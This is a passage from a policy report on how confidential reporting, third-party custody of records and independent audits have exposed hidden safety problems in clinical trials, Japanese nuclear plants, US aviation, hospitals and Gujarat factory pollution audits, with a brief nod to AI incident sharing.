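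Universities also register and report many trials late or not at all. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that reached their main completion date between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered only 64% in advance. Results had appeared in the registry, a journal or a conference abstract for 58% within two years and 81% within five. The law probably did not cover many of these trials, so the figures describe general practice rather than lawbreaking.

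ClinicalTrials.gov can have almost no results for trials the law does not cover. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 overdue trials without results there in October 2020, about nine in ten of those it examined. Only four of them were subject to the American law according to the tracking data it used, though the 2020 court ruling probably brought in more. Some of the universities may have published results elsewhere, but the contrast with the FDA's 29.6% suggests that a legal duty gets more results posted, even with weak enforcement.

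Enforcement has been weak. By 2022, the government could have fined sponsors more than $5 billion but had not done so, according to Turner and colleagues. The figure comes from the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford, which tracks compliance because the FDA does not do so publicly.

The 2026 messages were only reminders. BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* describes them as an extra step before any formal notice of noncompliance, which can lead to fines, injunctions or prosecution. Russo's (2026) *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* reports that the FDA sent such notices to Duchesnay and Addex in October.

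Enforcement is oddly weak given how easy violations are to find. Anyone with an internet connection can see when a registered trial has no results. Goldacre (2015), in *How to Get All Trials Reported*, argued for using audit and individual accountability to get results published. Registration makes such audits possible, including the Oxford tracker, which lists overdue trials by name and ranks their sponsors.

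Sponsors have a better record of completing studies and publishing the results when the FDA has a more direct interest in the findings. The FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company carries out further studies, or accepts the company's promise to do so. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported in July 2026 that companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs concerned and published the vast majority of the results (*Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*).

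### Checking results against patient records

A sponsor that posts everything on time can still give a distorted account. If the 2007 law had applied to Study 329, anyone could have seen that the four successful outcomes were not in the plan. But the suicidal behaviour would have been much harder to spot, because sponsors compile the adverse event tables themselves and could have labelled it "emotional lability" in the registry, as the journal article did.

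Researchers could discover the problem only by reading what the doctors had originally written, and GSK controlled those records. The company approved the plan for the reanalysis and, after negotiations, provided the case forms for all 275 patients, with identifying details removed. The researchers could view the roughly 77,000 pages only through a remote computer system. Le Noury and colleagues found this so slow that in practice only one person could do the work, and they checked the forms of just 93 patients, mainly those who had left the trial early. At least 1,000 pages were missing from those forms. In one form, a sheet listed pages 114 to 223 as missing, without explanation.

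## Nuclear power: falsified inspection records in Japan

Like GSK with its patient records, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) controlled the inspection records of its nuclear reactors, but its American contractor, General Electric (GE), had kept copies of some. In 2002 those copies helped reveal that TEPCO had hidden cracks from the Japanese government for years.

### The cracks and the leak test

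In August 2002 TEPCO and the government announced 29 cases, from the late 1980s and the 1990s, in which the company might have falsified records of its own inspections. TEPCO's *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified (16 cases)* describes the ones in which the company admitted improper conduct. Nine of the 16 concerned core shrouds, the steel cylinders that surround the fuel in a reactor. Typically the English version of an inspection report mentioned cracks or signs of them, but the Japanese version did not.

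At the Fukushima Daiichi plant, workers put four clamps on a cracked emergency cooling pipe and painted them black so nobody would notice. In 1998, government inspectors visited the plant after an anonymous tip about cracks in another reactor's shroud. TEPCO deleted the cracks from the report, and staff hid them from the inspectors with a metal plate.

According to *On TEPCO's False Inspection Records* (Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, 2002), the regulator also found problems in 16 of the 29 cases. In six, TEPCO might have broken rules on technical standards or record-keeping. In five, it might have failed to report a problem or reported it falsely. In the other five, its inspection practice was poor.

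In October 2002 TEPCO also admitted that in 1991 and 1992 its staff had rigged a government test of the containment at Fukushima Daiichi's first reactor. The containment is the sealed structure meant to hold in radioactive material during an accident, and the rules allowed it to leak no more than 0.5% a day. Staff pumped in compressed air to make the leak look smaller. The ministry responsible called the deception unprecedented and planned to close the reactor for a year.

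By mid-April 2003 TEPCO had shut down all 17 of its reactors, largely for new inspections. Hanaoka writes in *Social acceptance of nuclear power generation* that the region's electricity supply became critical that summer.

### Why staff hid the cracks

Maintenance staff cared most about finishing inspections on time and restarting the reactor, according to TEPCO's *Motives and Background to Problems with Maintenance Work at Nuclear Power Plants*. Reporting a crack threatened the schedule, partly because of the rules. The rules did not make clear which problems were serious enough that the company had to report them, and they held old reactors to the standards set when the reactors opened. Officials could also take a long time to approve a new repair method. Staff came to believe that they didn't have to report a crack if they thought it was harmless. They then falsified dates and earlier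 records to keep their story consistent.

A promise of reduced fines would have done little to change this, because staff feared delay, not fines. The company's explanation is plausible for the shrouds, but it doesn't excuse the containment test, because staff who had tampered with the measurement could not know whether the true leak was harmless.

In October 2003 the government made the companies' own inspections compulsory, assigned a new agency to review how those inspections were organised, and raised corporate fines for serious violations a hundredfold, according to the nuclear encyclopedia ATOMICA.

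TEPCO's checks on itself were less effective. After the scandal, TEPCO reviewed about a million pages of its own and its contractors' reports and found no contradictions or improper deletions. But Dawn reported that in 2007 the company admitted falsifying technical data on nearly 200 further occasions between 1977 and 2002. The review had covered only some of the company's records, and comparing documents cannot expose a false reading that appears in all of them.

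### The inspector's letter

The case began in July 2000, when Kei Sugaoka, an inspector who had worked for GE at Fukushima Daiichi, wrote to the trade ministry, which then regulated nuclear safety. A 2011 New York Times article, which the Carnegie Endowment republished, identifies him. Sugaoka said that a 1989 inspection had found six cracks in a steam dryer, which removes moisture from the steam before it reaches the turbine. He wrote that the cracks were bad enough to require a new dryer, but that he had been made to sign a report that left them out.

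The ministry asked TEPCO to look into it. TEPCO replied that it could not confirm the problem, and officials who inspected the reactor that September did not find it either, according to The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002). In January 2001 a new body within the ministry, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, took over the case. In June it suggested that TEPCO ask GE about the dryer, according to TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events*. The agency did not decide to ask GE directly until October 2001, 15 months after the letter.

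By June 2002, GE had described to TEPCO 26 cases beyond those Sugaoka had reported. It also gave the ministry copies of inspection documents that TEPCO had destroyed after a year, according to Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal*. GE was hardly independent, since TEPCO was its customer and had ordered GE staff to revise the dryer report. Nuclear Engineering International reported that GE suspended four employees during the investigation. Even so, GE's records made the deception much harder to sustain because TEPCO did not control them.

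On December 25, 2000, ministry officials revealed their informant's identity to TEPCO by sending it documents that carried his name and signature. He had asked in August to remain anonymous, but in November he had agreed that they could identify him to those concerned. A review panel appointed by the industry minister nevertheless called the disclosure extremely inappropriate, because the investigation did not necessarily require his name and the documents also contained private information. According to the New York Times, the disclosure effectively got him blackballed from the industry.

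The panel also criticised officials for not contacting the informant directly early on, and for not sooner using their legal power to demand information from TEPCO. It doubted that they had ever intended to tell the public promptly. NS Energy reported that the ministry denied a cover-up and said it could not go public before investigating.

### A regulator that needed the industry

The safety agency belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power and so had its own reasons to dislike bad news about reactors. The agency itself was in charge of policy on recycling nuclear fuel. When the scandal broke, the industry minister, Takeo Hiranuma, complained that TEPCO had damaged public confidence in nuclear energy, which he called "a pillar of the nation's energy policy", according to The Japan Times' *Koizumi, Hiranuma blast Tepco over alleged nuclear hazard coverup* (2002).

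This conflict of interest may explain the delay, but inexperience may too. Sugaoka's letter was the first since Japan passed a law protecting people who report wrongdoing at nuclear plants, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

The regulator relied on TEPCO for information. Officials asked the company whether the accusation against it was true and spent more than a year discussing its answers. On August 28, 2002, TEPCO gave the agency an analysis concluding that the suspect equipment still in use was safe. The next day, the agency announced that the 29 cases would have no serious direct impact on safety.

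### Earthquake data at Hamaoka

After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is independent of the industry ministry. In 2014 and 2015 another company, Chubu Electric, asked the new regulator for permission to restart two reactors at its Hamaoka plant, in an area prone to very large earthquakes.

Chubu had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might face. It said it had simulated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and chosen the one closest to the average. But on at least 105 occasions between 2012 and fiscal 2021, staff had generated many groups of 20 sets and then picked one, according to Japan Today's *Chubu Electric admits rigging quake-resistance data at nuclear plant*. In at least three other cases, they had chosen the wave first and adjusted the rest to fit. A panel of outside lawyers later found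 improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026).

A simple example shows how much room this leaves for manipulation. Suppose that simulated shaking ranges evenly from 50 to 150, so that a group of 20 waves generated without selection averages about 100. Someone who generates 100 groups can expect the mildest to average about 84. Someone who chooses the wave first can get an even lower average by taking one at 70 and adding 19 others that also average 70. In either case, a reviewer who saw only the final 20 would find that the chosen wave was the closest to their average.

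The regulator did not notice the problem. In September 2023 it approved Chubu's estimate of 1,200 gal (a unit of acceleration), according to The New Indian Express' *Japan scandal-hit nuclear plant operator head to resign*. A whistleblower told it about the manipulation in February 2025, according to *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*. From May it questioned Chubu in private, partly to protect the whistleblower, and in December the company confirmed the misconduct. The regulator handled the tip much better than its predecessors had handled Sugaoka's, and in less than half the time.

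However, after questioning began in the private inquiry, Chubu overwrote some of the data, according to *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up*. It could not have destroyed the evidence this way if an outsider had held the original files.

Chubu's staff had been warning the company since 2018, but it took no action. *Chubu Electric Execs Rapped Officials over N-Plant Screening Delay* reports that the president at the time knew of a decision not to respond to a warning in 2019. The outside lawyers found that executives had berated staff over delays to the restart, though they did not find that executives had ordered the manipulation. According to Jiji Press's Japanese report on the findings, the lawyers found that this pressure contributed to a policy of not telling the regulator about matters it might question. TEPCO's maintenance staff had hidden cracks under similar pressure.

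In September 2026 Chubu said it would withdraw its applications, and its president and chairman resigned, as World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports. In November Chubu announced disciplinary action against seven former executives, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026).

It is unclear how far the manipulation lowered the earthquake estimate. In its *Summary of the Report* (2026), published in March, Chubu Electric said it had been unable to confirm the effect. An opposition lawmaker has since urged the regulator to run its own analysis to help prevent a repeat, but the regulator declined, according to the Communist Party newspaper Shimbun Akahata (2026).

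### Confidential reviews in the United States

Rules that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1983 required American nuclear plants to notify it of significant events within hours and then file a written report. The Commission made these reports public. Plants also answer to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry-run body that keeps its reviews of them confidential.

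The industry founded INPO in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made much the same mistake. Their reactor was running at low power and was not damaged, but the operators at Three Mile Island received no clear warning about it.

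INPO also sends a team, including staff from other companies, to each plant roughly every two years. The team watches people at work, examines records and grades the plant, so it can find problems that the plant has not reported. The argument for keeping its findings confidential is that workers will talk more openly about mistakes, much as with Denmark's aviation reports, and that reviewers can write more bluntly.

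Secrecy could also make a bad review easy to ignore. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained why companies still took INPO seriously. After Three Mile Island, they believed that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every nuclear plant, so each had a stake in how the worst performer behaved. INPO announced plants' grades at a closed meeting of chief executives, where a poor grade was embarrassing, and the industry's insurer also took the grades into account.

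It probably helped that most electricity companies then had regional monopolies and lost little by helping one another. That would not be true of AI developers in an industry-run incident exchange.

Peer pressure still had limits. INPO repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s, with little effect. In March 1987 the Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and its two top executives left soon afterwards. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the presence of a powerful regulator.

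Accidents and emergency shutdowns became rarer at American plants in the decades after 1979, but the Commission also tightened its rules, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Outsiders cannot settle the question by reading INPO's reviews. The Critical Mass Energy Project, an advocacy group, sued for INPO reports that the Commission held, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let the Commission withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release such material to the public.

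INPO provides a form of third-party custody, but the companies it reviews also fund and govern it, which makes the lack of outside checks more worrying. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither the Commission nor INPO had caught the damage. The Commission's inspector general publicly criticised the Commission for letting the plant delay an inspection, partly to spare the owner the expense. INPO published no comparable account of its own reviews.

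## Aviation: safety reports held by NASA instead of the regulator

INPO depends on the companies it reviews, but aviation workers in the United States can send confidential reports to NASA, which neither employs nor regulates most of them. This arrangement began in the 1970s, after a kind of crash that another airline's crew had narrowly avoided.

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in poor visibility. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before that altitude was safe. The aircraft hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, discovered that another crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning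 Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that crew's airline told its own pilots what had happened, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

In April 1975 the FAA started a voluntary reporting programme to fill this gap. Pilots distrusted it because, as Eisenbraun explains in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, the FAA both polices American aviation and can punish violators. A pilot who reported a mistake was giving evidence to the agency that could suspend their licence. The FAA decided that people would report more if NASA received and analysed the reports, and the two agencies signed an agreement that August. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976.

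NASA had researchers who studied human error in aviation, but no power over anyone's licence. It runs the reporting system with money from the regulator, the FAA, but the FAA has promised not to ask for the original reports or for anything that would identify those involved.

### From the cockpit to the database

Suppose an airline pilot mishears an instruction and descends 500 feet below the assigned altitude. Nothing else happens, and the pilot decides to tell NASA, either by filling in a form online or by mailing a paper one. Controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators have their own forms.

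The form includes an identification strip with the pilot's name and contact details, which an analyst can use to call the pilot for more information. NASA then time-stamps the strip and returns it to the pilot without keeping a copy, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The pilot then has proof of filing, and NASA no longer has the strip to hand over if someone demands it.

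Analysts first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached. From all other reports, it removes anything that could identify the reporter or anyone else involved. The analysts are retired controllers, mechanics, and active or retired pilots, according to NASA, so they can usually tell which details matter for safety. The FAA said in 2021 that there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

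This form of custody is unusual because the holder deliberately gives up part of the record. It protects the pilot very well, but an investigator who finds the report ten years later cannot use it to trace the pilot and ask what happened.

If a report points to a hazard that somebody could fix, such as a confusing chart, NASA sends an alert to the organisation responsible. It issued 36 alerts in February 2026, including 13 about airports and eight about air traffic control equipment or procedures. NASA cannot make anyone act on them. Its *Program Outputs* acknowledges that the system has no operational authority and depends on the cooperation of others.

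NASA publishes a selection of the de-identified reports in a public database, online since 2006, and excerpts in a monthly newsletter. A pilot at another airline can therefore read about the misheard instruction, the kind of warning the pilots of Flight 514 needed.

### What immunity covers

A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA can also avoid punishment for it. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

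- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacked the qualifications or competence to fly.
- In the five years before the event, no FAA enforcement action had found that the pilot broke aviation law or regulations.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when they became aware of it or should have.

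A separate rule prohibits the FAA from using the report, or information derived from it, to punish anyone, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. This protection has no time limit and covers deliberate violations that are not crimes. The FAA can still act on what it learns from other sources. If a controller reports the descent, the FAA can open a case against the pilot, who then produces the stamped strip to avoid a penalty.

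These terms are more generous than those in Kaplow and Shavell's model, where a firm that reports a violation always pays a reduced fine. The pilot pays nothing, and filing does not make the FAA more likely to find out, so even a tiny chance of detection makes filing worthwhile. *NASA ASRS Reports*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), says that pilots often file to get the waiver. Martin, a lawyer who advises AOPA members, tells them to file even if they learn of a possible problem more than ten days after the event.

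The FAA can still record a violation without punishing it, so a pilot who benefits from the waiver cannot count on it again for five years. The waiver also protects only the person named on the strip. Gilbert (2007), in *NASA clarifies its Aviation Safety Reporting System*, reports that some pilots had tried to file jointly for themselves and a colleague. NASA told crew members to file separately, partly because several accounts of one incident give a fuller picture.

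The system loses little by excluding accidents, because an airline can rarely hide a crash and the NTSB has the power to investigate it. Near misses are much easier to hide, so investigators depend more on voluntary reports.

Air traffic controllers provide some evidence that protection encourages reporting. They had always been able to report to NASA, but their reports made up only about 1% of the total. The FAA then introduced a separate protected programme for them, which began sending copies of its reports to NASA in November 2009. In 2010 and 2011 the controllers' share rose to about 10%, and the reports became more candid and detailed, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Protection may not explain the whole increase, because the new programme also let controllers file online and forwarded their reports to NASA.

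### What fifty years of reports have achieved

NASA has received over 2.3 million reports and says it now generally gets more than 10,000 a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846:

| Who reported | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Airline and air taxi pilots | 4,695 | 53% |
| Private and other general aviation pilots | 1,418 | 16% |
| Flight attendants | 1,302 | 15% |
| Military and others | 672 | 8% |
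| Controllers | 266 | 3% |
| Mechanics | 260 | 3% |
| Dispatchers | 233 | 3% |

Few reports lead to an alert. General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023) gives a forecast of about 243 alerts for that year, or roughly one for every 400 reports. The rest may still be useful because researchers can look for patterns in them.

In a newsletter celebrating the system's fiftieth anniversary, NASA claims some of the credit for several important changes, including the 1981 rule that bars airline crews from non-essential tasks at critical stages of a flight and the cockpit system that warns pilots of a possible collision. It also says that railways and other industries have copied the model. But NASA admits that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented.

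It is also hard to say how often the alerts worked. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* shows that between 1999 and 2006 the yearly response rate to alerts and less urgent notices ranged from 24% to 36%. Some organisations that did not reply may have fixed the problem anyway.

NASA's totals, like other counts of voluntary reports, are a poor guide to safety. NASA (2021) recorded 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, and attributes the 39% fall to the drop in flights during the pandemic. The details in reports can also be unreliable. The FAA warns that experienced pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures.

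Reporting can be nearly complete for some kinds of event. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. The rate is probably this high partly because pilots who hit a bird usually know it and seldom have anything to hide.

### Warnings before the Washington collision

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an army helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was following a route along the Potomac River that passed under the approach to runway 33. A helicopter over the east bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would have been only about 75 feet below a landing aeroplane. The collision happened at about 278 feet.

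The NTSB released its final report in February 2026, as Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026) reported. The board's chair, Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gave Congress the full analysis. It showed that pilots, controllers and automatic systems had been recording close calls near the airport for years:

| Record | Period | What it contained |
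|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to airline safety programmes | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters, about 18 a year |
| Urgent cockpit collision warnings | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month within 10 nautical miles of the airport |
| FAA software that looks for risky encounters | October 2021 to December 2024 | About 390 a month in which an aeroplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically |
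| Radar-based flight data | 2018 to 2025 | About 5.6 a month in which a helicopter on one of two river routes came within 500 feet of an aeroplane |

NASA's database also contained warnings. A July 2015 report described a near miss between a helicopter and an aeroplane that was circling to land on runway 33, as the jet was when it crashed.

Radar recorded about 67 encounters a year within 500 feet, nearly four for each close call that pilots reported to the airline programmes. The comparison is rough, because pilots also used other reporting systems and may have reported some encounters at greater distances. Many pilots probably saw no reason to report these encounters. Controllers near the airport often relied on helicopter pilots to see an aeroplane and keep clear of it, so a pilot who had the other aircraft in sight could consider a close pass normal.

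Automatic records can also provide the rates that voluntary reports cannot. In *Written Testimony on NTSB Preliminary Report*, Homendy counted 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024, and 15,214 encounters within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, or about one for every 62 flights. In 85 of these encounters, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. She also reviewed encounters reported from 2011 to 2024 and found that the helicopter may have been above its maximum height in over half of them, as it was in the collision.

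The FAA's air traffic branch had access to most of these records, including NASA's. Its software generated 874 preliminary reports about the area around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff classified none of them as a near collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in that period. Reviewers mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and did not normally look for voluntary reports about the same event. The FAA also had no standard definition of how close was too close, which made it hard to compare airports or track changes over time. It had never used the radar data to count close encounters there.

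The companies and military units involved knew even less. The army did not take part in the main programme for sharing aviation safety data. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, took part but could not see the radar data. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that they were setting off collision warnings in other aircraft, and one changed its procedures when it found out.

Confidentiality may make this last problem worse. NASA removes the identities of everyone involved, so a pilot's report of a near miss is hard to use as a warning to the helicopter's operator. But confidentiality does not explain why the FAA failed to use its own radar and software, which recorded the encounters whether or not anyone reported them.

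After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, controllers at the airport formed a working group. They proposed moving or removing the part of the helicopter route beside the airport, and repeated the proposal in later years. Members recalled that their superiors gave little explanation for not adopting it. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying that hotspots were for movements on the ground.

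The controllers had identified the danger and suggested a solution, which is strong evidence that the problem was not simply a lack of analysis. They had no power to change the route. The FAA did, but it was also responsible for the route, so their warnings implied that it had made a mistake. NASA's custody of the reports protects people from punishment by the FAA, but the FAA can still ignore what they say.

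The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* includes in the probable cause the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on earlier recommendations. Other causes included heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, an overloaded control tower, and errors in the helicopter's altimeters. Better use of the data might not have fixed all of these, but moving the route would have kept helicopters away from that approach. The FAA removed that section of the route from its charts six weeks after the crash.

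Controllers said they felt comfortable using their confidential reporting programme, and they had filed 520 reports about the airport between 2011 and 2023. But some of the FAA's air traffic staff told investigators that they still feared retaliation for raising safety concerns. A promise not to suspend licences does little for employees who are worried about their managers. One specialist refused to speak until after retiring, and then described occasions when staff had not filed mandatory reports.

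The army had a different problem, which was a lack of hazard reports. Its pilots said they were comfortable raising concerns, but the brigade's safety manager said none of them had filed a hazard report of any kind in the year before the crash. The pilots did not explain why. Homendy cites research in which pilots said they don't file reports because of the effort, the possible consequences and doubt that reports would change anything.

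The NTSB recommended that the FAA define a close encounter and publish a database of them, which would let outsiders check for dangerous patterns without waiting for the FAA to do so. It also asked the FAA to tell everyone involved in a near collision promptly, while the relevant data still existed. It recommended that the transport department's inspector general audit how the FAA shares safety data and publish the results.

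### What hospitals do not send

American hospitals can also report confidentially to outside bodies called patient safety organisations, which were created by a 2005 law. These organisations collect reports from hospitals and other healthcare providers, analyse them and suggest improvements. They can be private or public, but regulators, accreditors and health insurers cannot run them. The material a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation is confidential, and lawyers generally cannot obtain it for use in court. These protections do not cover the patient's medical record, so a hospital cannot hide the original evidence by sending it to a patient safety organisation.

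The system of patient safety organisations differs from NASA's in two important ways. A pilot can write to NASA without asking the airline, but the hospital decides whether and how to work with a patient safety organisation. NASA also receives reports from the whole industry, while there were 108 separate patient safety organisations in 2023. These organisations can pass their data on to a national network of databases, but the government cannot require it. Only three to 13 of them did so each year between 2010 and 2022, according to HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025).

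HHS OIG found in 2019 that over half of acute care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and nearly all of those considered it valuable. But in 2025 it concluded that the programme had fallen short in promoting national learning. Some hospitals were reluctant to share data because they were unsure how far the law protected it. Others had to describe the same event differently for different bodies. For example, hospitals already sent Medicare data on patients' falls, which Medicare used to adjust their payments, but one patient safety organisation said the data did little to help prevent falls.

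A more basic problem is that hospitals cannot send reports of harm they have not recorded. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* explains why hospitals missed 86% of harm events in the 2012 count, which covered patients discharged in October 2008. In 61% of all events, staff did not think there was anything to report. In another 25%, staff did not report the event even though they commonly reported events of that kind.

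These figures suggest that confidentiality alone could have made only a limited difference. It might have persuaded staff to report some of the 25%, but it would not have helped with harm they did not recognise as reportable. But the explanations came from hospital administrators, who may have found it easier to admit to a misunderstanding than to a fear of blame.

The 2012 count is not a fair test of patient safety organisations, because they were only starting to operate in 2008. The 2025 count is a better test because it covered patients discharged ten years later. Most hospitals in that sample said they worked with a patient safety organisation, but hospitals missed 49% of the harm events. Even if hospitals had passed on everything they captured, these organisations could have learned of only about half the harm.

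The improvement between the two counts may have come more from hospitals searching for harm than from staff reporting it. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the events that hospitals captured, and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40%, according to Fierce Healthcare. These methods, like radar near an airport, can find an event that nobody has reported.

Hospitals often did little about the events they captured. HHS OIG had enough information to trace the follow-up for 48 of these events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of them and made improvements after 11. They gave much the same reasons for not investigating events as for not recording them. They thought the harm was unavoidable, that they already understood its cause, or that it was a known risk of the treatment.

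Outside inspectors could check whether a hospital's records are complete, but in 2012 hospital accreditors told HHS OIG they did not examine how hospitals collected incident reports unless they had already seen signs of a problem. In 2025 HHS OIG recommended that the agency in charge of Medicare make sure its inspectors prioritised the rule requiring hospitals to track and analyse harm. The agency neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, and HHS OIG closed it that November as unimplemented.

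## Factory pollution in Gujarat: auditors no longer paid by the firms they audit

An outside inspector is useful only if they report what they find. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, many heavily polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. For almost two decades, the factories chose and paid these auditors. In 2009 and 2010, researchers ran a randomised experiment to see what would happen if the factories no longer did so. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results, which are the strongest causal evidence on how to design an audit.

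### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1995 farmers sued Gujarat's government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The state's High Court responded by ordering yearly audits. An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

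The court had included some safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years, and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The board could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But a firm that disliked an honest report could hire a different auditor the next year, so auditors gained business by being known as lenient.

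Auditors charged so little that many probably did not take the samples. Plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. The board thought the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. Industry then went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board did not follow up on them, but lost the case.

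### What the experiment changed

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on all 473 plants in two industrial regions that appeared to need this type of audit. Most were textile factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
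- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor had been.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

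Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers check both groups of auditors against the same standard.

### Readings just below the limit

The difference was largest for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney gases, which the law limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings.

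Bunching like this could occur without fraud if plants cleaned up just enough to comply, or if the government had set a limit that most plants could narrowly meet. In either case, the colleges' readings would have bunched in the same place.

The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who was only protecting dirty clients would have no reason to make a clean plant look worse. More likely, auditors often invented a figure without measuring anything, and picked one that was legal but not good enough to attract attention.

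| Readings | Auditors | Colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Particulates just below the limit, old system | 73% | 19% |
| Particulates just below the limit, new system | 39% | 14% |
| All pollutants within the limit, old system | 85% | 56% |
| All pollutants within the limit, new system | 67% | 62% |

The last two rows are approximate because they come from the study's regression estimates. Under the old system, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the colleges'. The new system cut this gap to about five points. Some auditors evidently kept inventing figures, since their particulate readings still bunched below the limit.

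The improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Across both years, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one. When the researchers compared these firms' readings with the colleges', the effect was in the same direction but less precisely estimated.

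### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, reports a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The 0.21 figure also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

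The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most reason to improve because they faced the harshest penalties. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of its actions when readings were up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when they were above ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor.

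Because detection improved, auditors reported more pollution under the new system than under the old one, although the plants were emitting less. The hospitals' tallies of harm rose for the same reason.

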